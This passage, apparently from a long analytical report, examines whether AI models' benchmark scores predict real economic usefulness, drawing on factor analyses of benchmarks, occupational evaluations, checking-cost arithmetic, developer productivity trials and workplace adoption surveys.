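A correlation compares two tests at a time. Twelve tests have 66 pairs, and factor analysis tries to account for all 66 correlations with a few hidden quantities, or factors. In the simplest case there is only one factor, g, and each score has two parts:

score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is model i's level of the factor, and λⱼ is the test's loading, or how strongly results on that test depend on the factor. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, is specific to that test. The analyst first rescales every test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

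If this description is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, they share something that g does not cover, and a second factor may be needed. A computer searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations at once. The variation that the tests share is called the common variance, and analysts often report how much of it the first factor accounts for.

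In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor underlies people's performance on different mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a strong general factor in language models too. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared their scores on twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people, according to the paper.

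A general factor summarizes correlations between test scores, and it can arise without a single ability behind it. Krakauer recalls Godfrey Thomson's 1916 explanation, in which every test draws on a sample of many small processes and the samples overlap. A law exam and a programming exam, for example, both require a model to read the question, follow instructions and keep track of several conditions, so scores on the two would correlate even if there were no single "general intelligence". This matters to employers because a job might depend on a process that none of the exams sampled. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or something closer to achievement, such as how much a model has learned in training.

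Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the population of models and to benchmark sets that cover too little. The twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used, for instance, included no long professional tasks, so their general factor can't show whether exam results carry over to such work.

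### Do work benchmarks have a factor of their own?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this question using a set of tests that included work tasks. The scores came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu kept 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks that had enough scores.

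Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. GDPval covers professional documents, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether an agent can serve a simulated customer while following a company's rules. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, physics problems, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu's main results concern only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

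Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance. These results fit the view that high scores carry over to paid work, because a model's general performance explains most of its standing on the economic benchmarks.

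Some of this agreement comes from differences in release date, since an AI model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but the correlation would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance fell 14.9 points, from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. With only 96 configurations, the uncertainty was large, and the 95 percent interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. A similar correction lowered Krakauer's figure for five academic benchmarks from 90 to 77 percent.

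The correction probably removes too much, because newer models really are better. But it is relevant to a firm choosing between this month's models. The general factor helps less with that choice than a correlation of 0.79 suggests.

To test whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, Zhu decided in advance to use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those that arise by chance in random data of the same size. A factor's size, or eigenvalue, is measured in units of one benchmark's variance, so the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to 12. In the unadjusted scores, the first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the chance level of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below the chance level of 1.57. Only one factor passed after the date correction, too, so by Zhu's rule there was no distinct economic factor.

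Zhu also tried extracting three factors anyway. Each of the four economic benchmarks then loaded most heavily on the same factor, which looks like some evidence for an employability factor. But two non-economic tests also loaded heavily on it. One was a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu's original plan had counted as economic. The other was a test of broad knowledge that deducts points for hallucinations, and its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of the two customer-service tests. If this factor is real, it may reflect the ability to avoid hallucinations as much as the ability to do paid work.

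### A second test with a different answer

Zhu then withheld one economic benchmark and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven benchmarks. One version of the forecast used only the average of the eleven scores, which treats a model's overall ability as a single number. The other used three factors. For each round of forecasts, Zhu recalculated the factors without the models whose scores were being predicted, so that those scores could not influence the forecasts.

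The average alone explained 77 percent of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 81 percent. On Zhu's scale, where each benchmark has a variance of 1, the three-factor forecast's mean squared error was 0.037 lower than that of the average alone, with a 95 percent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The interval excludes zero, so the improvement was small but reliable.

This advantage held only for linear methods, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Zhu also tried two methods built from decision trees, which sort the models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. With these, the three-factor forecast was worse than the forecast from the average alone, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. The linear result deserves more weight because tree methods usually need more than 96 cases, and here they predicted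 less accurately than the linear methods even from the average alone. Still, Zhu's plan had not specified a method, and an advantage that depends on the choice of method is weaker evidence than the narrow interval suggests.

The two tests can give conflicting results because they measure different things. Parallel analysis tests whether some group of benchmarks has more in common, beyond the general factor, than chance would produce. The forecast tests whether knowing more than a model's average improves the prediction at all. Both results can be right, as school grades show. A pupil's average predicts the history grade well, and knowing that the pupil is good at languages and weak at science improves the prediction a little, even in a class too small to prove that "ability in the humanities" exists.

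Parallel analysis also sets a very high bar for a group of only four benchmarks. Suppose the four economic benchmarks correlated at 0.9 with one another, the other eight did the same among themselves, and the correlation between the two groups was 0.8. Anyone looking at the correlations would see two clusters, but the second eigenvalue would be only about 0.63. The correlation between the groups would have to fall to about 0.62 before the second factor passed the threshold of 1.57. Zhu's result therefore rules out a large separate ability that these four benchmarks share, but not a modest one. (Researchers who use looser rules find more factors. Maimon and colleagues, for example, got eight from 60 models on 44 benchmarks.)

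Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from eleven others, including the other three economic ones, so the study did not test whether academic scores alone predict performance at work. Zhu says hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be the sharper test, but did not run it. The gain from using several factors instead of one averaged 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks, which was more than on the economic ones. There is fairly good evidence that a single number leaves something out, but little sign that the missing part is employability.

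### Predicting results in particular occupations

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) compared models occupation by occupation in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. Their set of tests, EconEvals, follows the US Department of Labor's list of 1,016 occupations. For much of it, a language model plays a worker and writes the kind of request that worker might send to a chatbot. Wan and colleagues produced 50 requests per occupation for 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval. Ten models answered them, and another language model judged whether each answer was better or worse than a reference model's.

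If these cheap tests capture something about an occupation, they should rank the models much as GDPval does for the same occupation. The rank correlation was 0.67 on average, which means that among ten models, a model's places in the two rankings typically differ by about two. That much agreement is useful from tests that cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval by the team's estimate. But a buyer who relied on them could easily pick the wrong model from the top three.

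Wan and colleagues also compared their occupational tests with general benchmarks. In most comparisons, the occupational tests predicted the GDPval ranking at least as well as the general benchmark did, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. If work drew only on general ability, questions about the occupation should have had no advantage. The results therefore suggest that work also draws on something specific to the occupation, although ten models are too few to tell how much.

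Other results from the same project suggest that models have a general ability. The models ranked in nearly the same order across different kinds of work. Of the benchmarks that Wan and colleagues built from real users' requests, 37 had a clear winner, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won 35 of those. It may have been the best model at almost everything, or its style of answer may have suited the single model that did the judging. These results cover only single answers to written requests, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval is better at testing finished pieces of work and the use of tools.

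### The difference between rank and level

All these studies ask whether the models that do best on one test also do best on another. An employer has to know something else as well, namely how good the best model is. Suppose five models take an exam and then attempt a set of paid projects, with the following invented results:

| Model | Exam score (%) | Projects done to a professional standard (%) |
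|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 |
| B | 93 | 5 |
| C | 95 | 10 |
| D | 97 | 20 |
| E | 99.9 | 41 |

The models rank in the same order on the exam as on the projects, so the rank correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if the models had completed 52, 55, 60, 70 and 91 percent of the projects, or 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.1 percent. Model E could do nearly all the work in the first case and almost none in the second, with the same 99.9 percent on the exam. Ordinary correlation takes account of the size of the gaps between results, but it is about 0.93 for the original results and for both alternatives, because adding 50 to every result or dividing every result by ten doesn't change it.

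Factor analysis has the same limitation, since it begins by setting the average of every test to zero. A first factor could account for 74.5 percent of the common variance whether the models do superb or terrible work. A firm can use correlations to decide which model to try first, but not to determine whether that model could hold the job.

An exam can predict levels of performance, but only with more information. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, then fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index into an expected score. Fitting a curve requires results from a number of models on that benchmark, so an exam can predict the level of performance at work only after someone has measured how models perform that work. In the invented example, the share of completed projects roughly doubles from each model to the next, and someone who had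 seen the results for A to D might have guessed about 40 percent for E. But only a tenth of a point now remains on the exam. If the next two models both scored 100, the exam could not distinguish them, even if one completed 45 percent of the projects and the other 85.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best scores on three work benchmarks in February 2026 were 74 percent on GDPval, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the record on the last two. Someone using a general index could have predicted that Opus 4.6 would be near the top on all three benchmarks, but not that its scores on those two would be so far apart. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go with real usefulness, mainly as assistants to which people delegate isolated tasks. They do not think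 that high scores would mean the automation of whole professions.

Defenders of the view have a good answer to part of this. They need only claim that exam scores and performance at work rise together and that nothing in particular will stop the second from rising, not that 99.9 percent on an exam means 99.9 percent at work. Model E does twenty times as many projects as Model A, and if the trend continues, its successors will be employable whether or not anyone has identified a missing ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests one reason why the trend might continue. It notes that the general index correlated closely with the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. Perhaps the index rises largely because models can reason coherently for longer, which would also help them complete long pieces of work.

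### Training aimed at the tests

Whether the trend continues depends on why scores rise together, which correlations alone cannot show. Epoch AI contrasts the deep world with a "contingent" one, in which models have many unrelated abilities and developers have to improve each separately. Customers want a model that can do everything, so developers work on all of these abilities and the scores rise together. The correlations would look much the same as in the deep world.

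A small pattern in Epoch AI's benchmark scores gives some support to the contingent world. When Epoch AI removed the general dimension from the scores, the largest remaining pattern separated models that were good at office and computer tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the office end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as a bit of evidence.

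In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that he was puzzled by how well models did on hard evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

Sutskever's explanation starts from the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and developers don't have to think hard about which text to include because they use nearly all of it. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts exercises and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers have to choose these exercises. They want impressive scores at launch, so Sutskever suspects they "take inspiration from the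 evals", often without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, they will do better on the benchmarks than on other tasks.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models are like the first student, but even more extreme. A high competition score is much stronger evidence of talent when someone has barely practised than when they have practised nothing else.

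Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation, based partly on what he had heard about other companies, and cited no experiment. If he is right, the evidence from correlations is weaker, because GDPval and Terminal-Bench are also evaluations on which companies publish their scores. A developer that trains for both science exams and work benchmarks will see both scores rise, and the two will correlate, however its models perform in an actual office. Zhu similarly points out that both tests are confined to a leaderboard and don't show how models perform on real, independently assessed professional tasks.

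One reply is that developers can train models on work as well. In the interview, Patel raised the possibility that if winning programming contests does not give a model good judgment about a real codebase, developers can add exercises that require it. Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries. A model that has practised thousands of bookkeeping tasks does not need to generalise from contest problems to invoices.

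This reply may well save the forecast that models will become employable, but it gives up much of the original reason for it. Scores would carry over to work because developers had paid to cover that work, and exam results would be weak evidence about any occupation developers had not yet covered. How much they have to cover depends on how well models generalise from reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI still considered an open question in August 2026. Encouragingly, models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game they are unlikely to have practised, and they rebuild software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.

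A good deal of paid work is hard to turn into practice exercises. A developer can generate any number of invoices with known totals and have a computer mark the answers. It is much harder to write an exercise about whether the bookkeeper should remind the owner of the promise to Henley before the owner signs the larger contract, because the right answer depends on the people involved and may not become clear for months.

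## The view that the remaining gap lies in firms and rules, not in the models

Even a model that reminded the owner about Henley at the right moment might not get the bookkeeper's job. Someone has to sign the tax return, the accounting software has to accept the model's entries, and the owner needs a way to know the figures are right. Some people think obstacles like these explain most of the remaining gap between high scores and employment, and that today's models could already do much more work than firms give them.

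### Who answers for the work

A language researcher made a version of this argument in a 2020 comment on Finnveden's post, pointing out that people who do a job usually also have to answer for it. Besides turning the facts of a case into a verdict, a judge gives reasons that fit the rules, helps to shape those rules, and takes responsibility for the decision. The researcher thought most jobs involve some of this. When a machine takes over, the responsibility falls on the few people who built it or run it, and they may tolerate fewer mistakes from it than from staff.

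The researcher concluded that probably either useful automation needs near-perfect accuracy, perhaps above 99.99 percent, or models were already accurate enough and something else, such as the lack of an agreed way to assign blame, was holding automation back.

Nobody can fully explain a language model's answers, but Finnveden expected this to raise the required standard only a little, since people have been handing work to unaccountable machines for a couple of centuries. A self-driving car may need to be more than 99.99 percent reliable because its mistakes can kill. For many other tasks, including customer service and routine emails, Finnveden thought an error rate of 0.1 to 1 percent would be acceptable. People already rely on translation software and spelling checkers that make more mistakes than that.

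The spelling checker is a weak comparison because the user sees each suggestion and can reject a bad one in a second. Nothing draws attention to a wrong entry in the accounts, so whether a 1 percent error rate is tolerable there depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake does and how hard it is to find.

The researcher answered with the example of a journalist, whose task is to report the news and not just to write something that reads like an article. A journalist has to decide what is newsworthy, choose whom to call, judge which sources to trust and keep promises to them. This describes the job well, but it weakens the case that the obstacle is accountability. An editor can take responsibility for a model's article, as editors do for a junior reporter's, but that doesn't replace the phone calls, and making them well requires ability.

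The same confusion appears in more recent versions of the argument. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) write that the heads of leading AI companies agree that evaluation, not capability, limits deployment. One of their examples is Anthropic's chief executive saying that AI systems are not reliable enough to work fully autonomously where the stakes are high. But unreliability is a fault in the system. Better evaluation would usefully show a firm how often the system fails, but would not make it fail less.

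### Connecting a model to other software

The researcher's second argument was that AI is hard to integrate with existing software. Conventional programs depend on exact agreements about what one part passes to another, so a single wrong value can cause errors in every part that depends on it. Other people's software can also be the only obstacle. Google Duplex imitated a human voice to book tables by telephone, which the researcher noted would have been unnecessary if restaurants had adopted a sensible standard for online booking. Finnveden replied that the difficulty has an upper limit, because a model that can use the same screens and telephones as a person needs no special connection.

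*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the surrounding software matters. The paper examines CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and obtain the stated result. The benchmark is saturated. On a corrected 39-task version, the top agent solved every task and the next four each missed one.

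These results depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the tasks in one scaffold and 51.3 percent in another at the same reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes in those scaffolds differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Picking the right scaffold for each task would have raised either model's score to 100 percent.

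That result strongly supports the integration argument, because it means neither model lacked what any of the tasks required. But it also makes the models look better than they would in practice, because nobody can know in advance which scaffold will work, and a model that gets several attempts at a task will sometimes succeed by luck.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours. A model produces its own version almost at once, and a person needs 3 hours to check it. If the version is good enough, the firm uses it. If not, the person discards it and does the task from scratch. When a is the share of versions that pass, the expected time is

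3 + (1 − a) × 10 hours

With 41 percent acceptance this comes to 8.9 hours, and the firm saves a little over an hour per task. With 21 percent it comes to 10.9 hours, so the firm would have done better without the model. (These are roughly the rates that Anthropic reported in November 2026 for its own Claude Fable 5.2 and for GPT-6 Astra on a test built from freelance projects.)

More generally, let T be the time the task takes a person and c the time it takes to check. The model saves time if

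c + (1 − a)T < T, which simplifies to a > c / T

The model saves time only if the acceptance rate exceeds the ratio of checking time to working time, which is 30 percent in the example. Faster checking can save as much time as a better model. If the check took 1 hour instead of 3, the firm would need 8.9 hours per task even at 21 percent acceptance, the same as with the better model and the 3-hour check. Even if a model never failed, the firm would still spend 3 hours checking each task until it knew that the model never failed.

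This is the best argument that part of the gap lies outside the models, but it has limits. At an acceptance rate of 41 percent, the model fails more often than it succeeds, and reorganising the firm does not change that. The argument applies most clearly when the model is nearly always right and people check everything anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every failure and never rejects good work, that the model costs nothing to run, and that explaining the task to it takes no time. It counts an hour of checking as equal to an hour of work, although checking often needs a more senior person. All of these assumptions, except that the checker never rejects good work, make the model look better than it is.

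Other simplifications make the model look worse. A firm can give it only the tasks it is good at, or let it try again after a failure. Above all, people seldom throw away nearly finished work. If repairing a failed version took 4 hours instead of 10, the expected time at 21 percent acceptance would be about 6.2 hours, turning the loss into a substantial gain.

Extending the calculation to unchecked work helps explain the disagreement about accuracy. Suppose the firm skips the check and loses L hours in total when a failure goes unnoticed. The expected loss is then (1 − a) × L. At an error rate of 1 percent, checking takes 3.1 hours on average, including the occasional repeat, so skipping the check saves time on average if a failure loses the firm less than 310 hours. At 0.1 percent, the limit rises to about 3,000 hours. Finnveden's error rates are low enough for an internal sales chart, but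 perhaps not for a tax return that could lead to an investigation. So the researcher and Finnveden could both be right about the tasks they had in mind.

Firms could also save time by checking only the doubtful cases, if the model could identify them. Nadgir and colleagues had five agents rate their confidence after each CORE-Bench task. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time, but their average confidence was only 32 percent, and their ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The firm has to spend the extra time checking, but the cause is the agents' inability to judge their own answers.

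### Trials of people working with AI

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study of how much an AI agent helps people do the work once a benchmark is saturated. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with two or three people attempting each paper. They used an agent running GPT-5.4 in half of the 50 sessions and no generative AI in the other half. Each session had a three-hour limit.

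Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help after the evaluator started it. In one of the others, it made major errors and the evaluator had to redirect it.

Here high scores did carry over to real papers outside the benchmark, at least for the same kind of task, but the conditions were favourable. The evaluators were co-authors of the study, and nobody established whether the reproductions were correct. All the papers had results that took less than 45 minutes to compute. The evaluators could also compare the agent's result with the published figure straight away, so c was small, whereas the owner of the building firm has no published figure for what Henley owes.

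An earlier and much better-known trial found the opposite. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

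Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20 percent.

The checking formula suggests one reason for the slowdown. These developers knew their code extremely well and could finish a task in about two hours, which makes T small. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had very strict standards, which makes checking slow. So AI had to be right unusually often to save any time. Becker and colleagues stress that the result does not mean AI was useless in other settings, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

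Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits saved 4 percent of their time, and that interval also included zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one described avoiding anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay probably also put people off. The real saving was probably greater, but the trial can't show by how much.

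Because the experiment had become so hard to run, METR turned to a survey. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The median for speed was higher, at 3 times, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that would have taken days but isn't very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Their caution seems sensible, given how wrong the developers in that trial were about their own speed.

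### Adoption in 2026

Many people use AI at work, but few use it for most of what they do. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. Daily use was 44 percent in technology companies and 29 percent in finance. Among employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 65 percent said in May that it helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

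The U.S. Census Bureau surveys firms instead of employees and gets lower figures. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter, and Fortune reported a quarter of businesses in December. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

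These percentages give a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by employment, the share for the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18 to 32 percent. The paper also looks at what firms do with AI. About two thirds used it only to assist with tasks that people were still doing, and 2 percent had reduced employment because of it. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

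Larger organisations use AI a lot but gain little profit from it, and the reason is unclear. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in *The state of AI in 2026*. Eighty percent of those who used AI in their jobs said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were now using AI on a large scale.

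McKinsey says the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". About 6 percent of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the view that firms are the obstacle, but McKinsey sells advice on reorganisation, the group contained only 92 people, and firms may redesign their work because AI already does it well.

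The gap between 80 and 37 percent may have more ordinary explanations. People may overestimate their own gains, as the developers did. Real gains may also be too small or too scattered to show up in a company's accounts. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. If searching and writing take up a fifth of someone's week, halving that time saves a tenth of the week.

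Software development shows what can happen when one step gets faster and the others don't. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. It reports that individual output had risen, but that time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a similar problem with the automatic tests that code must pass before release, where success rates had fallen to a five-year low of 70.8 percent. Slow review is an organisational problem, but the increase in bugs may not be, since bugs come from the person or AI tool that wrote the code.

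### Anthropic's own engineering

If firms are the main obstacle, AI should do far more in a company that understands it, wants to use it and can reorganise quickly. Anthropic is such a company. Infobae reported that, according to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

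This isn't true of a typical bank or builder, and the difference can't be due only to the models, because other firms can buy most of what Anthropic sells. Anthropic has stronger models that it has not released, but that alone would hardly explain so wide a gap. Its engineers also know what the models are good at, and it doesn't need an outside supplier to connect Claude to its systems.

The figures do not show that engineers have become 45 times as productive. Becker and colleagues warned that AI can make code longer without making it do more, and *Vibe Coding* makes the same objection to an earlier internal study at Anthropic, which counted the changes that each engineer completed. Code is also unusually easy to check, since a computer can run it against thousands of tests in minutes. A firm of bookkeepers that took up AI with the same enthusiasm would face a much larger c, because its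 work is harder to check.

Because Anthropic has so few organisational obstacles to using its models, the work its engineers still do is a good place to look for abilities that the models lack. Some of that work may be supervision that the company requires for safety, whether or not the model needs it. But deciding what to build, and noticing when a program passes its tests but does the wrong thing, are closer to the judgment that employers pay for.

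### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Slow adoption is compatible with both explanations. A firm will limit a model to small tasks and check everything it does if either the firm's own rules or the model's mistakes are the problem. Comparisons that change only the model or only the firm are more informative.

The METR trials come close to changing only the model. The first trial found that AI slowed developers down, but within about a year, ten of the same developers seemed to be working faster with AI on similar projects. Open-source projects had not reorganised in the meantime, which suggests that the tools of early 2025 were the limit. However, the developers had also gained experience, and the confidence interval for the later result includes zero.

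The opposite comparison would follow many firms that all use one model. If the obstacle lies in firms, results should vary widely, and new companies organised around AI should need far fewer employees than their competitors. Even the best-run firms should get stuck on the same kinds of task if the obstacle is a missing ability. Another test would follow a firm that keeps an old model for several years. Its gains should keep growing for as long as it is still learning to use the model, but level off early if the model has reached its limits.

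To separate concerns about accountability from concerns about quality, a firm could give managers finished work without telling them whether a person or a model produced it. If they accepted both equally often, but rejected the model's work once they knew its source, their objection would not be about quality. Managers who can be sued might still have good reason to object.

Failure records would help too. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failed CORE-Bench runs by cause. In 18, the agent calculated the wrong thing. Another 17 ran out of time, and 6 failed because the agent could not get the necessary software packages to work. An employer could log the work it rejects in the same way, with separate entries for a wrong result, a missing document, a system the model could not open and a correct result that nobody would sign.

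The bookkeeper's case shows why the second and third of those entries matter. A model might charge Henley for the disputed delivery because the owner made the promise by phone and nobody wrote it down. A person hired that morning would make the same mistake. A fair test would give the model everything an experienced employee would have had, including the phone calls, the old emails and permission to ask the owner. If it still sent the wrong invoice, the gap would be in the model rather than in the firm or its rules.

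## Reading and writing: what full marks leave untested

Even with every old email about Henley, a bookkeeper would still have to read them properly and write a suitable reply. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 all 10 points for reading and writing in 2025, which makes literacy a good test case for what full marks leave out. The points come from four kinds of task:

| Part (points available) | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
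|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and words (1) | Count the r's in "raspberry" | 0 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension (3) | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual | 2 | 3 |
| Writing (3) | Write a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise | 3 | 3 |
| English usage (3) | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 1 | 3 |

GPT-4 lost its four points for technical reasons. Language models receive text as tokens, often several letters long, so GPT-4 had trouble with the letters inside a word. Its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) was too small for long documents, and its working memory was too imprecise for careful proofreading. GPT-5 overcame all three problems. GPT-4 already had full marks in writing in 2023, so the battery cannot show whether later models write better.

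The pass marks suit a definition based on a well-educated adult. For writing, a model needs only 4 out of 6 on the essays of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. For long documents, it should score above 55 percent on a test called LongBench v2 and hallucinate less than 1 percent of the time on another test. *LongBench v2* reports a human baseline of about 54 percent. A model can therefore meet the LongBench v2 threshold while getting nearly half the questions wrong, about as many as people do.

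### One item and one work task

The warranty item uses an electric bicycle manual. One sentence states that the battery has a two-year warranty, and the question is "What is the warranty period for the battery?" The question specifies which fact to find and shares its main words with the sentence that contains the answer.

The work task comes from GDP.pdf, a benchmark by Surge AI. It provides a medical review of the Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a group of inherited disorders of connective tissue. The user asks which subtypes are linked to mutations in the TNXB gene and what distinguishes them. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* shows how Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered and how a judge marked the answer against 11 criteria.

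A good answer here needs about ten facts, including the missing protein, the typical skin symptoms and the pattern of inheritance. Gemini found them all, though nobody told it how many there were.

The model also has to decide what to leave out. The review describes a related condition, CAH-X, that involves the same gene and similar symptoms but is not a separate subtype. Gemini listed CAH-X as a subtype, so it met 10 of the 11 criteria and failed the task. A specialist might forgive the mistake because Gemini described the condition reasonably well, but a less expert reader would probably copy it.

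All-or-nothing marking is much harsher than marking a single fact. If a model has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of 11 independent criteria, its chance of passing the whole task is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent.

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 questions from professionals in ten fields and reported that the best model passed 30.7 percent in July. By late November, the best result in Artificial Analysis' version was 33.4 percent. Surge AI lists 35 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 34.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark includes only questions that at least two leading models had failed, so these scores do not show how often models fail at ordinary office questions. Still, Astra, which came out months after the benchmark, failed about two thirds of the questions despite its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

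### Long, contradictory and incomplete records

Models are now very good at answering set questions about long texts. AA-LCR, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of documents that average 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. Answering them requires combining information from several documents, such as the annual reports of different companies. At launch, the best model scored 69 percent, while individual people typically got 40 to 60 percent right on their first attempt (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By November 2026, the best score on a revised version was 88.7 percent (Artificial Analysis, *AA-LCR v1.1*).

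Office files are harder because they often contradict one another. Someone corrects a deadline in a chat message, for example, but leaves the old date in the project plan. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, simulated 30 projects whose 7,140 records include the superseded versions. For each of 1,613 questions, search software picks out 10 or 50 records and passes them to the model. The best model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, got these percentages right:

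| Type of question | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stated fact | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Resolve a conflict between sources | 36.3 | 55.2 |
| Recover or trace earlier versions | 32.5 | 56.1 |
| Recognise that the records do not contain the answer | 65.5 | 72.4 |

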